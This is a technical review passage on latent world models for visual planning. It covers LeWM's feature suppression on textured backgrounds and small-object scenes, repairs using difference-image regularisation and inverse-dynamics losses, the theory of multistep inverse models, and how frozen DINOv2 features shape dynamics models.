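Karmann and colleagues do not report how LeWM performs on plain backgrounds under their settings, so estimating the size of the drop requires results from other papers. Oberweger, Schwingshackl and Murschitz (2026), in *Does Latent Planning Survive Point Clouds?*, reran the released LeWM models on the original tasks, with ten sets of 50 episodes each, and also measured how often random actions succeed.

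| Task | LeWM, plain (published) | LeWM, plain (rerun) | LeWM, wood | Random actions, plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom | 87 | 85.6 | 28.8 | 25.2 |
| Reacher | 86 | 82.0 | 5.2 | 10.8 |
| PushT | 96 | 86.4 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| Cube | 74 | 69.8 | 43.6 | 46.0 |

The published rates come from Maes and colleagues. On PushT and Cube, they are higher by one attempt in 50 than the figures cited earlier from the same paper.

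On wood, LeWM did not clearly beat random actions on any task. Its 43.6% on Cube is about what a robot that never moves would score. *LeWAM* (Fu, Siebert and colleagues, 2026) measured 42.7% for doing nothing. That score is high because the usual test checks only whether the cube is within 4 centimetres of its target. When the test also required the gripper to reach its position in the goal image, doing nothing succeeded in only 2.7% of episodes. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) reports 56% for doing nothing under a different protocol, and rescales Cube scores to count only the improvement above that level. With 42.7% as the starting point, LeWM-Flat achieved about 22% of the possible improvement on wood and MotionJEPA about 62%.

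Karmann and colleagues trained with batches of 64, while Maes and colleagues used 128. Oberweger and colleagues ran 30 rounds of CEM on every task, instead of 10 on every task except PushT. They also report that the published TwoRoom result used goals 100 steps away and a budget of 150 actions, although the LeWorldModel paper's text gives 25 and 50. These differences in protocol can shift a score by several points, but they are unlikely to explain a fall to 20%. LeWM averaged 81% on plain backgrounds when Oberweger and colleagues reran it, and 77.5% in the rerun reported in *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026).

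Probes on the wooden scenes support feature suppression as the cause. On PushT, the average probe error for the pusher's position was 121 units with LeWM, 56 with LeWM-Flat and 9 with MotionJEPA. On TwoRoom, the error for the agent's position was 45 with LeWM and 1.5 with MotionJEPA. But probe error does not explain every planning result. On Reacher, probes recovered the joint angles no better from the inverse-dynamics latents than from LeWM's, with errors of about one radian, yet planning succeeded in 49% of attempts with inverse dynamics and 5% with LeWM.

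### Predicting what changed between two frames

MotionJEPA keeps LeWM's encoder and predictor and adds a regulariser called DISReg. It starts by subtracting each frame from the next, pixel by pixel. The fixed wood grain cancels, while a moving object leaves traces at its old and new positions. A second encoder, with the same architecture as the main one, turns this difference image into a vector $d_t$. A small network then has to predict that vector from the latents of the two frames:

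$$d_t = \mathrm{DiffEnc}(o_{t+1} - o_t), \qquad \hat d_t = \mathrm{DiffPred}(z_t, z_{t+1}).$$

The full loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{MSE}(\hat z_{t+1}, z_{t+1}) + 0.25\, \mathrm{SIGReg}(z) + 2\, \mathrm{SIGReg}(d) + 0.5\, \mathrm{MSE}(\hat d_t, d_t),$$

where MSE is the squared error averaged over coordinates.

Without SIGReg on $d$, the second encoder could collapse to a constant output, which the small network could predict without any information from the latents. SIGReg forces the vectors to vary, and they can vary only with what the difference images show. The main encoder therefore has to store enough about both frames for the small network to infer what changed.

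An encoder that copies only the background no longer reaches zero loss. It gives both frames the same latent $s$, which contains no information about the movement if movement and background are independent. If $d_t$ has the standard Gaussian distribution that SIGReg requires, the best prediction is its mean, zero, and the average squared error is 1. This error has a weight of 0.5, so the encoder's loss is at least 0.5.

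DISReg does not require the latents themselves to follow any particular distribution over time, which may be why MotionJEPA's paths stay straighter than LeWM-Flat's. DISReg also needs no action labels or image decoder. The second encoder increases the compute needed for training, but planning uses neither of the added networks.

With the same weights in all three games, MotionJEPA kept every feature's error below 0.1. Errors grew when the probe used predicted latents instead of encoded ones. After rollouts of up to five steps, the error was 0.24 for the cactus in Dino and 0.35 for the cross in Golf. Errors on predicted latents matter for planning because the goal cost uses a latent from the end of a rollout.

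DISReg adds moving features to the latent but does not remove the wood texture. In Golf, MotionJEPA encoded the texture's position more accurately than LeWM did. On the planning tasks, images decoded from MotionJEPA's latents lost most of the fine grain but kept the broad structure of the background. Karmann and colleagues consider keeping this structure desirable, since static parts of a scene can include goals and obstacles. They did not test goals photographed on a different table, where the remaining grain could add to the goal cost.

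### Why the static term still matters

Removing the term $0.25\,\mathrm{SIGReg}(z)$ made planning on wood worse, even though it is the part of the loss that favours static features. Mean success fell from 81.8% to 65.4% at 25 steps and from 70.3% to 49.2% at 50. Reacher fell most, from 71.2% to 24.8% at 25 steps, while PushT and TwoRoom hardly changed.

Karmann and colleagues conclude that the latent has to preserve the overall state as well as the changes. If an object stays still between two frames, as the cube in Cube does until the gripper lifts it off the table, it does not appear in the difference between them. DISReg's other terms therefore do not directly require the latent to record the object's position. A planner still needs that position because it compares whole scenes.

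But the block in PushT is also still for much of an episode, and success there fell by less than two points. SIGReg also spreads the latents evenly in all directions, and this second effect could matter more on Reacher. The goal cost weights all coordinates equally, so without SIGReg a few directions with large variance could dominate the distance to the goal. Removing SIGReg takes away both effects, so the experiment can't separate them.

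### When the change is irrelevant

DISReg rewards the latent for encoding any visible change, whether or not the agent caused it. This helps in Golf, where the player must avoid bars that no action can move. With inverse dynamics alone, the latent lost those bars completely. In Dino, the same property led MotionJEPA to encode the clouds, which have no effect on the dinosaur, but the latent had room for the relevant features too.

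This could become a weakness if the background moves. Suppose a television plays behind the wooden table. Its picture fills much of every difference image, so the second encoder can satisfy SIGReg by encoding the picture alone, and predicting $d_t$ then requires latents that store the picture. The ordinary prediction loss discourages storing a picture that changes at random, but it would do little to discourage storing one that moves smoothly, because smooth motion is largely predictable.

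If the camera shakes, each small shift moves the wood grain by a few pixels, so the subtraction no longer cancels the grain, and its edges appear all over the difference image. Even with a steady camera, a moving object uncovers wood that was hidden behind it, but this adds grain only where the object has been.

Karmann and colleagues tested planning only with fixed backgrounds. The closest evidence on moving backgrounds comes from latent action models, which try to infer unlabelled actions from the changes between video frames. *Segment to Focus* (2026) explains that, without distractors, the agent's actions are the most efficient explanation of these changes. In *Object-Centric Latent Action Learning* (2025), moving backgrounds reduced the performance of LAPO, one such method, by a factor of 2.7, or 4.4 when camera positions and colours also varied. These models imitate recorded behaviour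 instead of planning, so the same factors may not apply to MotionJEPA.

*Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors* (2025) found that a small number of true action labels improved results considerably. MotionJEPA's training data already include the actions, and adding inverse dynamics raised its mean success on wood from 81.8% to 86.4% at 25 steps. No one has tested whether MotionJEPA with inverse dynamics would also keep a moving background from filling the latent.

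## Scenes in which actions change little of the image

LeWM can fail to represent the agent even when the background is plain. In *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves*, Strohm, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report that their LeWM succeeded in 98% of attempts on PushT but reached the goal in only 3 of 1,200 attempts when trained on scenes with a few small objects on an empty canvas. Adding a loss that makes the agent's actions recoverable from the latents restored much of the lost performance.

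### Small objects on a plain canvas

Strohm and colleagues built their benchmark, SLIM, to test planning from written instructions, so its scenes contain several objects for the instructions to distinguish. The results below all use goal images instead. The camera looks down on a disc that pushes small coloured objects towards coloured zones. On the easy level, only the disc has to reach a zone. On the medium level, the disc, the object and the zone lie in a straight line. The hard level offsets them so that the disc has to steer the object as it pushes, and the very hard level places them far apart. The training data are 10,000 episodes of scripted nudges and pushes with no goal.

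When the same random actions were applied in SLIM and PushT, 0.37% of the image's pixels (about 190) changed during one predictor step on SLIM, compared with 0.64% (about 320) on PushT. The objects account for most of the difference. Over 25 time steps of random actions, PushT's large block moved 27 units in a simulator frame 512 units wide, while a SLIM object moved only 1.1 units because a small disc rarely hits a small object.

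The tasks themselves are feasible. A scripted controller that reads the simulator's state solved every easy, medium and hard scene, and 28% of the very hard ones, in the same number of steps.

### Locating the fault

A probe on LeWM's latents predicted the disc's position with an average error of 163 units, barely better than the error of about 165 from always guessing the mean position. The encoder had therefore lost the disc's position before the predictor or the planner used the latents.

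The predictor could do little with such latents. After ten steps, its error was 12.4 times the distance that the true latent moves in one step, and simply copying the current latent forward would score about 10. Strohm and colleagues also fed it $K = 32$ random actions from the same starting latent and computed

$$\text{action sensitivity} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}_k\big[\hat z_{t+1}^{(k)}\big]}{\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \big\lVert \hat z_{t+1}^{(k)} - z_t \big\rVert_2^2},$$

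which compares how much the predictions differ between actions with how far they move at all. The value was 0.67 on PushT and 0.0004 on SLIM.

As a result, the goal cost barely varied. Across 1,000 random action sequences, its standard deviation was 0.1% of its mean, so CEM had almost no basis for choosing its best candidates. On the easy level, the cost's ranking of action sequences was uncorrelated with their ranking in the simulator.

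Feature suppression describes this better than collapse, the term Strohm and colleagues use, because SIGReg still keeps the latents spread out. Changing SIGReg's weight to a third or three times its default gave at most one success in 400 attempts. Strohm and colleagues did not test what the latents contained instead. The colours of the objects and the positions of the zones are likely candidates, since both differ between episodes and the zones never move within an episode.

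### Making more of the image respond

Strohm and colleagues suggest that an encoder loses little by ignoring the disc and the objects because they contribute little to the change between frames. This can't be the whole explanation, because the prediction loss compares latents, and an encoder can represent a small object as strongly as a large one. The number of pixels an object covers may matter mainly at the start of training, when the latents probably respond only weakly to a small disc and can easily lose it. This may have happened with the moving dot. On PushT, the canvas is the same in every episode, so SIGReg has little to spread across the latents except the positions of the agent and the block.

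To test the role of visible change, they altered the simulator and retrained LeWM on the same amount of data each time. They also trained a version with the inverse-dynamics loss described below. For this test, they measured the share of the image that changes under each environment's own random actions, which is 0.35% for standard SLIM and 0.57% for PushT.

| SLIM setting | Share of image that changes | LeWM success | Success with inverse dynamics |
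|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.35% | 0.005 | 0.323 |
| Objects with twice the radius | 0.36% | 0.000 | 0.335 |
| Larger, faster disc and lighter objects | 1.10% | 0.100 | 0.558 |
| Still larger disc, light objects | 1.65% | 0.530 | 0.595 |

The colours and zones were present in all four settings, so static content alone does not explain the failure. The failure does not require extra objects either. When Strohm and colleagues trained LeWM on scenes with a single red object, its latents still barely responded to actions.

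The sweep does not identify the exact cause, because its last two settings enlarge the disc and also make the objects easier to move. Strohm and colleagues make no claim about which change matters more. These settings also make the task somewhat easier, although random actions still succeed in only about 4% of attempts. Each result comes from one training run.

The measurement is also imperfect because it uses random actions, while the models train on scripted pushes. At least one object moves in 67% of the scripted transitions on standard SLIM. Doubling the radius therefore probably changed more of the training images than the measured 0.36%, yet LeWM still failed. The share of changing pixels is a useful warning sign, but these experiments don't establish a threshold for other scenes.

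### Recovering the action from two latents

The repair is an inverse-dynamics loss like PLDM's, with a small network $h$ as the action decoder:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{enc}} = \lVert h(z_t, z_{t+1}) - a_t \rVert_2^2.$$

If the encoder copies only a fixed background, the two latents contain no information about the action, and the best $h$ can do is output the average action. The loss then stays at the variance of the actions, $\mathbb{E}\lVert a_t - \mathbb{E}[a_t]\rVert_2^2$. Although the background encoder satisfies SIGReg, it can't lower this loss any further, so training pushes it to encode whatever the action moved.

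Strohm and colleagues apply the same network to the predicted latent as well:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{out}} = \lVert h(\mathrm{sg}(z_t), \hat z_{t+1}) - a_t \rVert_2^2.$$

The stop-gradient, $\mathrm{sg}$, treats $z_t$ as a constant, so this term trains the predictor and $h$ but not the encoder. The method adds both terms to LeWM's loss with a weight of one, keeps SIGReg, and discards $h$ before planning.

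| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard | Very hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWM | 0.7% | 0% | 0.3% | 0% |
| LeWM with inverse dynamics | 99.0% | 24.3% | 15.7% | 0% |
| Best fixed direction, ignoring the goal | 12% | 20% | 0% | 0% |

The disc's position became readable to within 8.5 units. Navigation is essentially solved, but pushing is not. Success on the medium level is weak evidence of planning because moving in one well-chosen direction does nearly as well. Success on the hard level is stronger evidence because no fixed direction works there. The loss also raised success on PushT from 53% to 83% when the planning horizon was twice its usual length.

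### What the controls rule out

Strohm and colleagues removed or changed parts of the repair to find out which part mattered. Each number below is the mean success over all four levels for one training run.

| Version | Success |
|---|---|
| LeWM | 0.0% |
| Loss on predicted latents only | 1.0% |
| Loss on encoded latents only | 29.0% |
| Both losses | 36.8% |
| Both losses, with actions shuffled between examples | 0.3% |
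| Frozen DINOv2, no inverse dynamics | 4.8% |
| Frozen DINOv2, both losses | 16.3% |

Training only the predictor to reveal the action barely helped, which rules out the explanation that the latents were good and the predictor merely ignored the actions. Training only the encoder recovered most of the gain. Shuffling the actions removed the gain, even though the network $h$ and the amount of computation stayed the same, so the gain requires actions that match the images, not just extra parameters or an extra training signal.

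The general-purpose visual features from the frozen DINOv2 encoder do not replace the missing action signal. But this is a limited test of DINOv2, because a small trainable layer compresses the encoder's output to 192 numbers, whereas DINO-WM keeps the full grid of patches.

Success also depends on the weight of the loss. At a weight of 0.1, success was 41% on the easy level and 1% on the hard level. At 0.3, the model solved the easy level but reached only 7% on the hard one. Action sensitivity doesn't reflect these differences, since it was about the same at weights of 0.1 and 1. Across 28 trained models, every one with a sensitivity below 0.05 failed, while success among those above that value ranged from 1% to 83%. Sensitivity can therefore be used to rule out models that will plan badly, but not to pick the best one.

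### Inverse dynamics without SIGReg

Inverse dynamics can also prevent collapse without SIGReg. In *Sensorimotor World Models*, Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf (2026) trained a model, SMWM, with only two loss terms, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{enc}}$, and tested what it encodes in images of moving dots. When actions controlled one dot and another moved at random, the 64-dimensional latent varied in almost exactly two directions, enough to encode the controlled dot's position. With two independently controlled dots, it varied in four.

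In another test, a triangle moved and rotated. When the actions controlled only its position, a decoder trained on the latents drew a round blur in the right place. When the actions also controlled its rotation, the decoder drew a sharp triangle pointing the right way. The images were of the same kind in both cases, so the difference came from whether the actions included rotation.

The distractors in these tests move at random, so the prediction loss also discourages encoding them. A fixed background affects neither term of SMWM's loss, so the loss neither rewards nor penalizes encoding it. That may be enough in practice, because without SIGReg the latents don't have to vary in every direction. Inverse dynamics did lead to far better planning than LeWM on the wood-textured tasks.

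On plain backgrounds, Ivashkov and colleagues measured 84% success on Cube for SMWM and 59% for SIGReg, while the two performed similarly on TwoRoom, Reacher and PushT. They chose the single weight $\lambda$ separately for each task by comparing planning results across a sweep, and the values ranged from 0.1 to 30. The weight still needs careful tuning, since the best value for TwoRoom left Reacher close to random performance.

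*Delta-JEPA* gives the action decoder only the difference $z_{t+1} - z_t$ instead of the two latents side by side. In recorded demonstrations, the state alone often suggests the action, so a decoder that receives a complete latent can guess well without using the change between latents. Taking the difference removes this shortcut and cancels any part of the latent that stays constant. The full method recovers five consecutive actions from the difference between the latents at the start and end of the sequence.

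The comparison below gives planning success in per cent. Both action-decoding versions omit SIGReg.

| Training signal | TwoRoom | Reacher | PushT | Cube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIGReg (LeWM) | 74.9 | 79.9 | 84.5 | 64.1 |
| Action from both latents | 95.9 | 80.3 | 76.5 | 78.6 |
| Action from their difference | 100.0 | 81.3 | 89.1 | 79.3 |

Most of the gain on TwoRoom and Cube comes from inverse dynamics itself. On PushT, recovering the action from both latents did worse than SIGReg, and only recovering it from their difference did better.

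### Which noise the loss can ignore

The theory behind inverse dynamics predates these models. Efroni, Misra and colleagues (2021), in *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics*, describe an agent walking beside a pond. The state splits into an endogenous part $s$, such as the agent's position, and an exogenous part $\xi$, such as the ducks, which evolve separately:

$$T(s', \xi' \mid s, \xi, a) = T(s' \mid s, a)\; T_\xi(\xi' \mid \xi).$$

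They also assume that a single image is enough to identify both parts. "Exogenous" has a narrower meaning here than in the wooden-table example, because $\xi$ is not allowed to influence $s$. The table's rim stops the block, so it cannot be part of $\xi$.

Suppose the policy that recorded the data chose its actions from $s$ alone. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an action given the images $x$ and $x'$ before and after it is

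$$P(a \mid x, x') = \frac{\pi(a \mid s)\, T(s' \mid s, a)}{\sum_{b} \pi(b \mid s)\, T(s' \mid s, b)}.$$

The factors for the ducks' movement and for the rendering of the image are the same for every action, so they cancel, and the best prediction doesn't depend on $\xi$. This holds whether $\xi$ is static, slow or random in every frame, and however much of the image it covers. *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models* (Lamb, Islam et al., 2022) shows that it also holds for images several steps apart.

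The cancellation fails if the recorded actions depended on the noise. If a human operator pushed more slowly in dim light, for instance, brightness would help predict the action, so training would favor keeping it in the encoding. Predicting over several steps does not solve this. *Discovering What You Can Control* (2026) notes that such models remain vulnerable to distractors that vary with the controlled state, and removes the correlation by choosing actions at random.

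The result also does not require an encoder to discard anything, because an encoder that copies the whole image predicts the action just as well. Lamb and colleagues therefore choose the smallest encoder among those with the lowest loss. They approximate this choice by limiting the latent to a finite set of codes. The repaired LeWM has no such limit, and its SIGReg term has the opposite effect because it requires all 192 coordinates to vary.

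### Why one step can miss part of the state

A one-step model can also discard too much, because recovering an action requires only local information. In a variation on an example by Lamb and colleagues, a robot stands on a ring of six positions and can step left, step right or stay. An encoder gives opposite positions the same latent, with A for positions 1 and 4, B for 2 and 5, and C for 3 and 6.

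A move from A to B must be a step right, a move from A to C must be a step left, and staying at A must be no movement, so the inverse model makes no mistakes. The forward predictor is also perfect, because a step right always leads from A to B, from B to C and from C to A. Both terms of SMWM's loss can therefore be minimal even though the latent can't distinguish one side of the ring from the other. If the robot is at position 1 and the goal is position 4, the goal cost is already zero because the two positions have the same latent.

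In two steps from position 1, the robot can reach position 3 only by stepping right twice, and position 6 only by stepping left once and staying once, in either order. Both positions have latent C, but only the route to position 3 begins with a step right. A model that predicts the first action can lower its loss by giving the two positions different latents.

Lamb and colleagues' method, AC-State, uses this idea with intervals of up to $K$ steps:

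$$\mathcal{L} = -\log P\big(a_t \mid f(x_t), f(x_{t+k}); k\big), \qquad 1 \le k \le K,$$

where $f$ is the encoder. They tested it on a real robot arm that moved between nine positions, with a television, flashing lights and toy birds in view. After six hours of random movements, the one-step model ignored the distractions but merged three positions in the middle row. A probe identified the arm's position with 86.75% accuracy from its latents and 99.83% from AC-State's. With an autoencoder, accuracy was 20.8%.

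AC-State provably recovers the complete endogenous state under strict conditions. There must be finitely many states, movement between them must be deterministic, and any state must be reachable from any other in at most $K$ steps. The data must also cover the states well, and the actions must not depend on the noise. Efroni and colleagues' earlier algorithm instead predicts which whole sequence of actions led to an image, and merges sequences it cannot distinguish. The number of samples it needs grows with the number of endogenous states but does not depend on the number of exogenous ones. This algorithm requires episodes that start from nearly the same endogenous state, while AC-State can learn from one long recording.

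Longer intervals are not always enough either. *Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need* (Levine, Stone and Zhang, 2024) describes a periodic environment with five states on which AC-State fails. The paper adds a loss for predicting the next latent, which restores the guarantee but makes training harder because the target latents keep changing. JEPAs already have this forward loss, but SMWM and the repaired LeWM lack the longer interval. Among these models, the five-step version of Delta-JEPA comes closest to combining the two. The guarantees do not cover continuous states and actions, so they apply to none of these models.

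### Learning from video without actions

All these methods need recorded actions. Misra, Saran and colleagues (2024) prove in *Towards Principled Representation Learning from Videos for Reinforcement Learning* that learning to predict future frames from unlabelled video can recover the state efficiently when the only noise is independent in each frame. They also prove that when exogenous noise persists over time, learning a compact representation from video can take exponentially more samples than learning it from data with actions.

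A video of two people walking does not show which of them the agent controls, and a small representation may encode the wrong person. Action labels identify the person the agent controls because only that person's movements match them.

In experiments on a grid world and two simple shooting games, Misra and colleagues found that contrastive learning across time was especially fragile to noise, since it can achieve a low loss using the noise alone. Predicting future frames was more robust but worked less well as the noise increased. ACRO, a multi-step inverse method that uses the recorded actions, still performed well.

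LeWM receives the actions, so this theorem does not explain its failure on SLIM. The SLIM data contained the information, but LeWM's loss did not require the encoder to use it.

### Late effects, rarely moved objects and uncontrollable features

Inverse dynamics works best when an action has a visible and immediate effect. Suppose pressing a button opens a door ten frames later. The arm's movement is enough to recover the action, so a one-step loss does not directly train the encoder to represent the door. A longer interval helps only if it covers the delay. Momentum causes a similar problem in PointMaze, because two images show how far the ball moved but not the velocity it already had. Ivashkov and colleagues acknowledge that their single-image encoder misses velocities and suggest giving it a short history. None of the planning studies isolates either problem.

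Objects that actions rarely move are a more common problem, because the pusher's movement usually reveals the action by itself. On PushT, linear probes explained 66% of the variance in the block's orientation from SMWM's latents and 93% with SIGReg. Delta-JEPA's latents were similarly weak on the block's location, with a squared error of 0.189 compared with LeWM's 0.041, but Delta-JEPA still planned better than LeWM.

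On SLIM, the repaired LeWM encoded the objects' positions to within about 15 units, even though they help little in recovering the action. This is possibly because colliding with an object changes where the disc goes, so storing the object helps to predict the disc. SIGReg, which SMWM and Delta-JEPA omit, may also have helped by requiring more variation in the encoding than the disc alone can easily supply.

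Even a latent that contains the objects gives the planner little guidance if the planner's random candidate actions rarely touch them. On SLIM's medium level, the candidates in CEM's first round moved the target object by a median of only 2.6 units, and the correlation between the latent cost and the true outcome was 0.12, compared with 0.84 on the easy level. When Strohm and colleagues gave the planner images of intermediate stages as successive goals, success rose from 27% to 62% on the medium level and from 16% to 55% on the hard level. The world model was unchanged, so much of the remaining failure came from planning a long push towards a single distant goal.

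Inverse dynamics has the most trouble with features that matter but that no action can change. A multi-step loss can still make the latent encode a fixed wall, because the first action on the way to a distant point depends on where the wall is. A one-step loss can do this only when the agent is touching the wall. Neither loss preserves a cue like Pendharkar's, which affects only the reward, unless the recorded actions depended on it. Ivashkov and colleagues think it is good to discard what is irrelevant to the training actions, but planning around a moving obstacle requires the obstacle's position.

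Keeping SIGReg alongside inverse dynamics provides another way to encode uncontrollable features in the latent, but SIGReg does not favour walls over irrelevant details such as wood grain. *CF-JEPA* criticises both LeWM and SMWM for failing to separate controllable from uncontrollable information within the latent. Separating them would let a planner treat each part differently, but the uncontrollable part would still contain both obstacles and irrelevant features, such as a television in the background.

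## What frozen pretrained encoders pass on to the dynamics model

LeWM's latent lost the ball in Pong and the disc on SLIM because training could remove them. DINO-WM avoids this failure by keeping the weights of its DINOv2 encoder fixed. Its latent therefore retains any information DINOv2 encodes about the block, along with irrelevant details such as the wood grain.

### What the dynamics loss can still change

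As in the Koopman analysis, part of the prediction loss comes from unpredictable variation in the next latent. Training the encoder can shrink this part by discarding features that are hard to predict. When the encoder is frozen, this part is constant, so training can only improve the predictor.

With a frozen encoder, the predictor has to reproduce every feature it receives. Zhou and colleagues sum DINO-WM's loss over all the patches, weighting each entry equally. If the block covers 10 of the 196 patches, about 95% of the loss terms come from other patches. A static table is easy to predict, but a flickering television adds an error that the predictor can't remove. A smoothly moving background may be worse, since the predictor can lower its loss by learning that motion, possibly at the expense of learning the block's.

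### How DINOv2 learns its features

Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023), in *DINOv2*, trained the network on 142 million still images using self-distillation, in which a student network learns to match a teacher network. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's earlier weights. The two networks receive different crops of the same photograph, and each outputs a probability for every one of a set of learned categories. The student minimises

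$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DINO}} = -\sum p_{\text{teacher}} \log p_{\text{student}}.$$

A similar loss trains the student to match the teacher's output for image patches hidden from the student. A regulariser also pushes each image's features away from those of its nearest neighbour in the batch.

None of these losses compares consecutive frames, so they don't reward a feature for being slow. They may still favour backgrounds, because two crops of a photographed table usually share its wood grain, and a hidden patch of grain is easy to infer from the patches around it.

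Oquab and colleagues tested simple classifiers on the frozen features. The classifiers identified the type of texture in an image 83% of the time using features from a mid-sized model, and the type of place 63% of the time using features from the smallest. A linear layer could also estimate what kind of object each image patch belonged to and how far away it was. The features thus contain much of the information a robot needs and a lot of information irrelevant to its task.

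### The first principal component

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. For patch vectors $x_1, \dots, x_N$ with mean $\bar x$, it starts from the covariance matrix

$$C = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} (x_i - \bar x)(x_i - \bar x)^\top.$$

The first principal component is the unit vector $v_1$ that maximizes the variance along its direction, $v_1^\top C v_1$. Each later component $v_k$ has the largest variance $\lambda_k$ among the directions perpendicular to the earlier ones.

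Oquab and colleagues kept only the patches with a positive score $v_1^\top (x_i - \bar x)$, and these outlined the main object of the photograph. A new PCA on those patches matched corresponding parts of different objects in the same category. DINOv2 was trained without labels for objects or parts. But the evidence consists of example pictures, so it does not show how often the separation fails.

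Later work has used the same method on other images. *Oh-A-DINO* (2025) also finds that the first component shows which pixels belong to foreground objects, and repeats the PCA on the foreground to obtain masks that do not cut across objects. *Evaluating General Purpose Vision Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2023) removes the background from X-ray, CT and MRI scans this way, but notes that the task is easier because such scans vary less than natural images. The component's sign is arbitrary, so PCA alone does not show whether positive or negative values mark the object. *Neural Semantic Surface Maps* (2023) uses the network's attention to decide.

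The separation is less reliable for thin objects. *FoRIS* (2026) examines retinal blood vessels and roads in satellite images using DINOv3, DINOv2's successor. In the early and middle layers, patches on a vessel or road look much like their surroundings, and the strongest responses often follow lighting or texture. In deeper layers, the vessels and roads become somewhat more distinct, but their branches and crossings still do not form a single group. This is a general limitation of patch features, even though *DINOv3* (2025) shows sharper and less noisy PCA maps than DINOv2's. The same problem could affect a robot's thin gripper or a cable.

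*DINOv2 Rocks Geological Image Analysis* (2024) points out that most evidence for this kind of spontaneous segmentation comes from natural images similar to the training data. PushT images are flat drawings of a disc and a T, which look very different from natural photographs.

### High variance is not the same as harm

The principal components are perpendicular unit vectors, so the squared distance between two patch vectors is the sum of their squared differences along each component. For two patches drawn at random, its expected value is

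$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - x' \rVert_2^2 = 2 \sum_k \lambda_k.$$

A component with 40% of the total variance therefore contributes 40% of the expected squared distance. It also contributes 40% of the training loss at the start, because a predictor that always outputs the mean has a loss of $\sum_k \lambda_k$. Learning to predict the high-variance components lowers the loss most.

These weights describe random pairs of patches, but the planner compares patches at the same position in a predicted scene and a goal scene. If both patches show wood, the component that separates foreground from background adds almost nothing to the distance, however large its variance. If the block covers that position in only one scene, the component adds a lot. High variance helps here because it makes the distance sensitive to where the block is. A component that encoded lighting could have the same variance and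 seriously harm planning if the goal photograph were darker than the current scene.

The foreground isn't always relevant, either. A person walking behind the robot could be the most prominent object in the image. A feature's variance indicates how much it can contribute to the distance between latents, but whether it misleads the planner depends on how it differs between the predicted and goal latents.

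Encoder size also affects distances. On one simulated robot-arm task, Terver and colleagues found that relative differences in distance to the goal were about ten times smaller with a large DINOv2 encoder than with a small one. They suggest that the large encoder stores more information, which brings different states of the same scene closer together. Larger encoders improved planning on real robot recordings but not in simulation.

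### Image encoders and video encoders

Zhou and colleagues trained the same kind of predictor on four sets of frozen features, using scenes whose appearance did not change. R3M is an encoder pretrained for robotics, and ResNet-18 is a standard image classifier. The table gives planning success in per cent.

| Frozen features | PointMaze | Wall | Reacher | PushT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R3M | 94 | 34 | 40 | 42 |
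| ResNet-18 | 98 | 12 | 6 | 20 |
| DINO, one vector per image | 96 | 58 | 60 | 44 |
| DINOv2, grid of patches | 98 | 96 | 92 | 90 |

The first three encoders all represent each image as a single vector, so the differences between them suggest that pretraining matters. The large jump in the last row probably comes mostly from keeping the spatial grid. PointMaze is too easy to distinguish between any of the encoders.

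Terver and colleagues found that the image encoders DINOv2 and DINOv3 had a clear advantage in planning over the video encoders V-JEPA and V-JEPA 2. They compared large encoders of the same architecture family, using 256 patches per time step. The V-JEPA encoders learn by predicting the features of hidden parts of a video, which might seem a better basis for predicting motion.

Their explanation is that DINO features separate objects more finely than V-JEPA features, which spread information about an object over overlapping groups of patches. When an object moves, the DINO features of only a few patches change, which makes the motion easier for the predictor to learn. This is plausible, but the experiment did not vary the sharpness of object boundaries independently of the encoders' other differences.

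The video encoders in the comparison require at least two frames, so Terver and colleagues duplicated each frame and encoded the pair as a motionless clip. This worked much better than encoding the real sequence, but the resulting features contained no motion. The predictor had to infer velocity from successive latents, and giving it two time steps of context instead of one improved planning considerably. The result therefore supports DINO as an encoder of single frames, but is weaker evidence of what a video encoder could contribute if a planner made good use of its motion features.

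DINOv3 clearly beat DINOv2 only in the two most photorealistic test environments, DROID and the simulated kitchen Robocasa. On the simple maze and wall tasks, models with DINOv3 trained more slowly and ended with lower success rates. So a stronger general-purpose encoder is not always better for a particular robot.

Comparisons of complete systems are less one-sided. V-JEPA-2-AC adds an action-conditioned predictor to a frozen V-JEPA 2 encoder. Terver and colleagues corrected an error in its rollout loss, retrained it, and compared it with DINO-WM and with their own best model, which uses DINOv3 here. The Robocasa columns give success rates in per cent. The DROID column scores how closely the planned actions match the recorded ones.

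| System | Robocasa, reach | Robocasa, place | DROID |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | 19.1 | 21.7 | 39.4 |
| V-JEPA-2-AC | 16.2 | 33.1 | 42.9 |
| Best model of Terver and colleagues | 25.4 | 30.7 | 48.2 |

V-JEPA-2-AC beat DINO-WM on two of the three measures, even though V-JEPA 2 was the weaker encoder in the controlled comparison. The systems also differ in their predictors and training, which evidently affect the results too. The Robocasa results vary a lot between training runs and checkpoints, so the small gap on placing does not show that V-JEPA-2-AC is better than the last model.

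### A smaller latent inside the frozen features

*Back to Parsimonious Latents* (Fu, Feng et al., 2026) argues that frozen features waste the predictor's capacity on textures, lighting and backgrounds. Its model, TC-WM (task-centric world model), keeps DINOv2 frozen but adds a trainable linear projection from its features to a smaller latent $z_t$. The predictor and planner use only this latent.

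To decide what the projection should keep, TC-WM uses proprioception $s_t$, a robot's measurements of its own body, such as joint angles and gripper position. With $x_t$ for the frozen visual features together with an embedding of the proprioception, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \hat z_{t+1} - z_{t+1} \rVert_2^2 + \lVert \hat s_{t+1} - s_{t+1} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda_{\text{align}} \mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} + \lambda_{\text{rec}} \lVert \hat x_t - x_t \rVert_2^2.$$

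The model predicts the next latent and the next proprioceptive measurements. The alignment term is a contrastive loss that matches one part of the latent to the robot's current measurements. In the last term, a linear decoder reconstructs $x_t$ from the latent.

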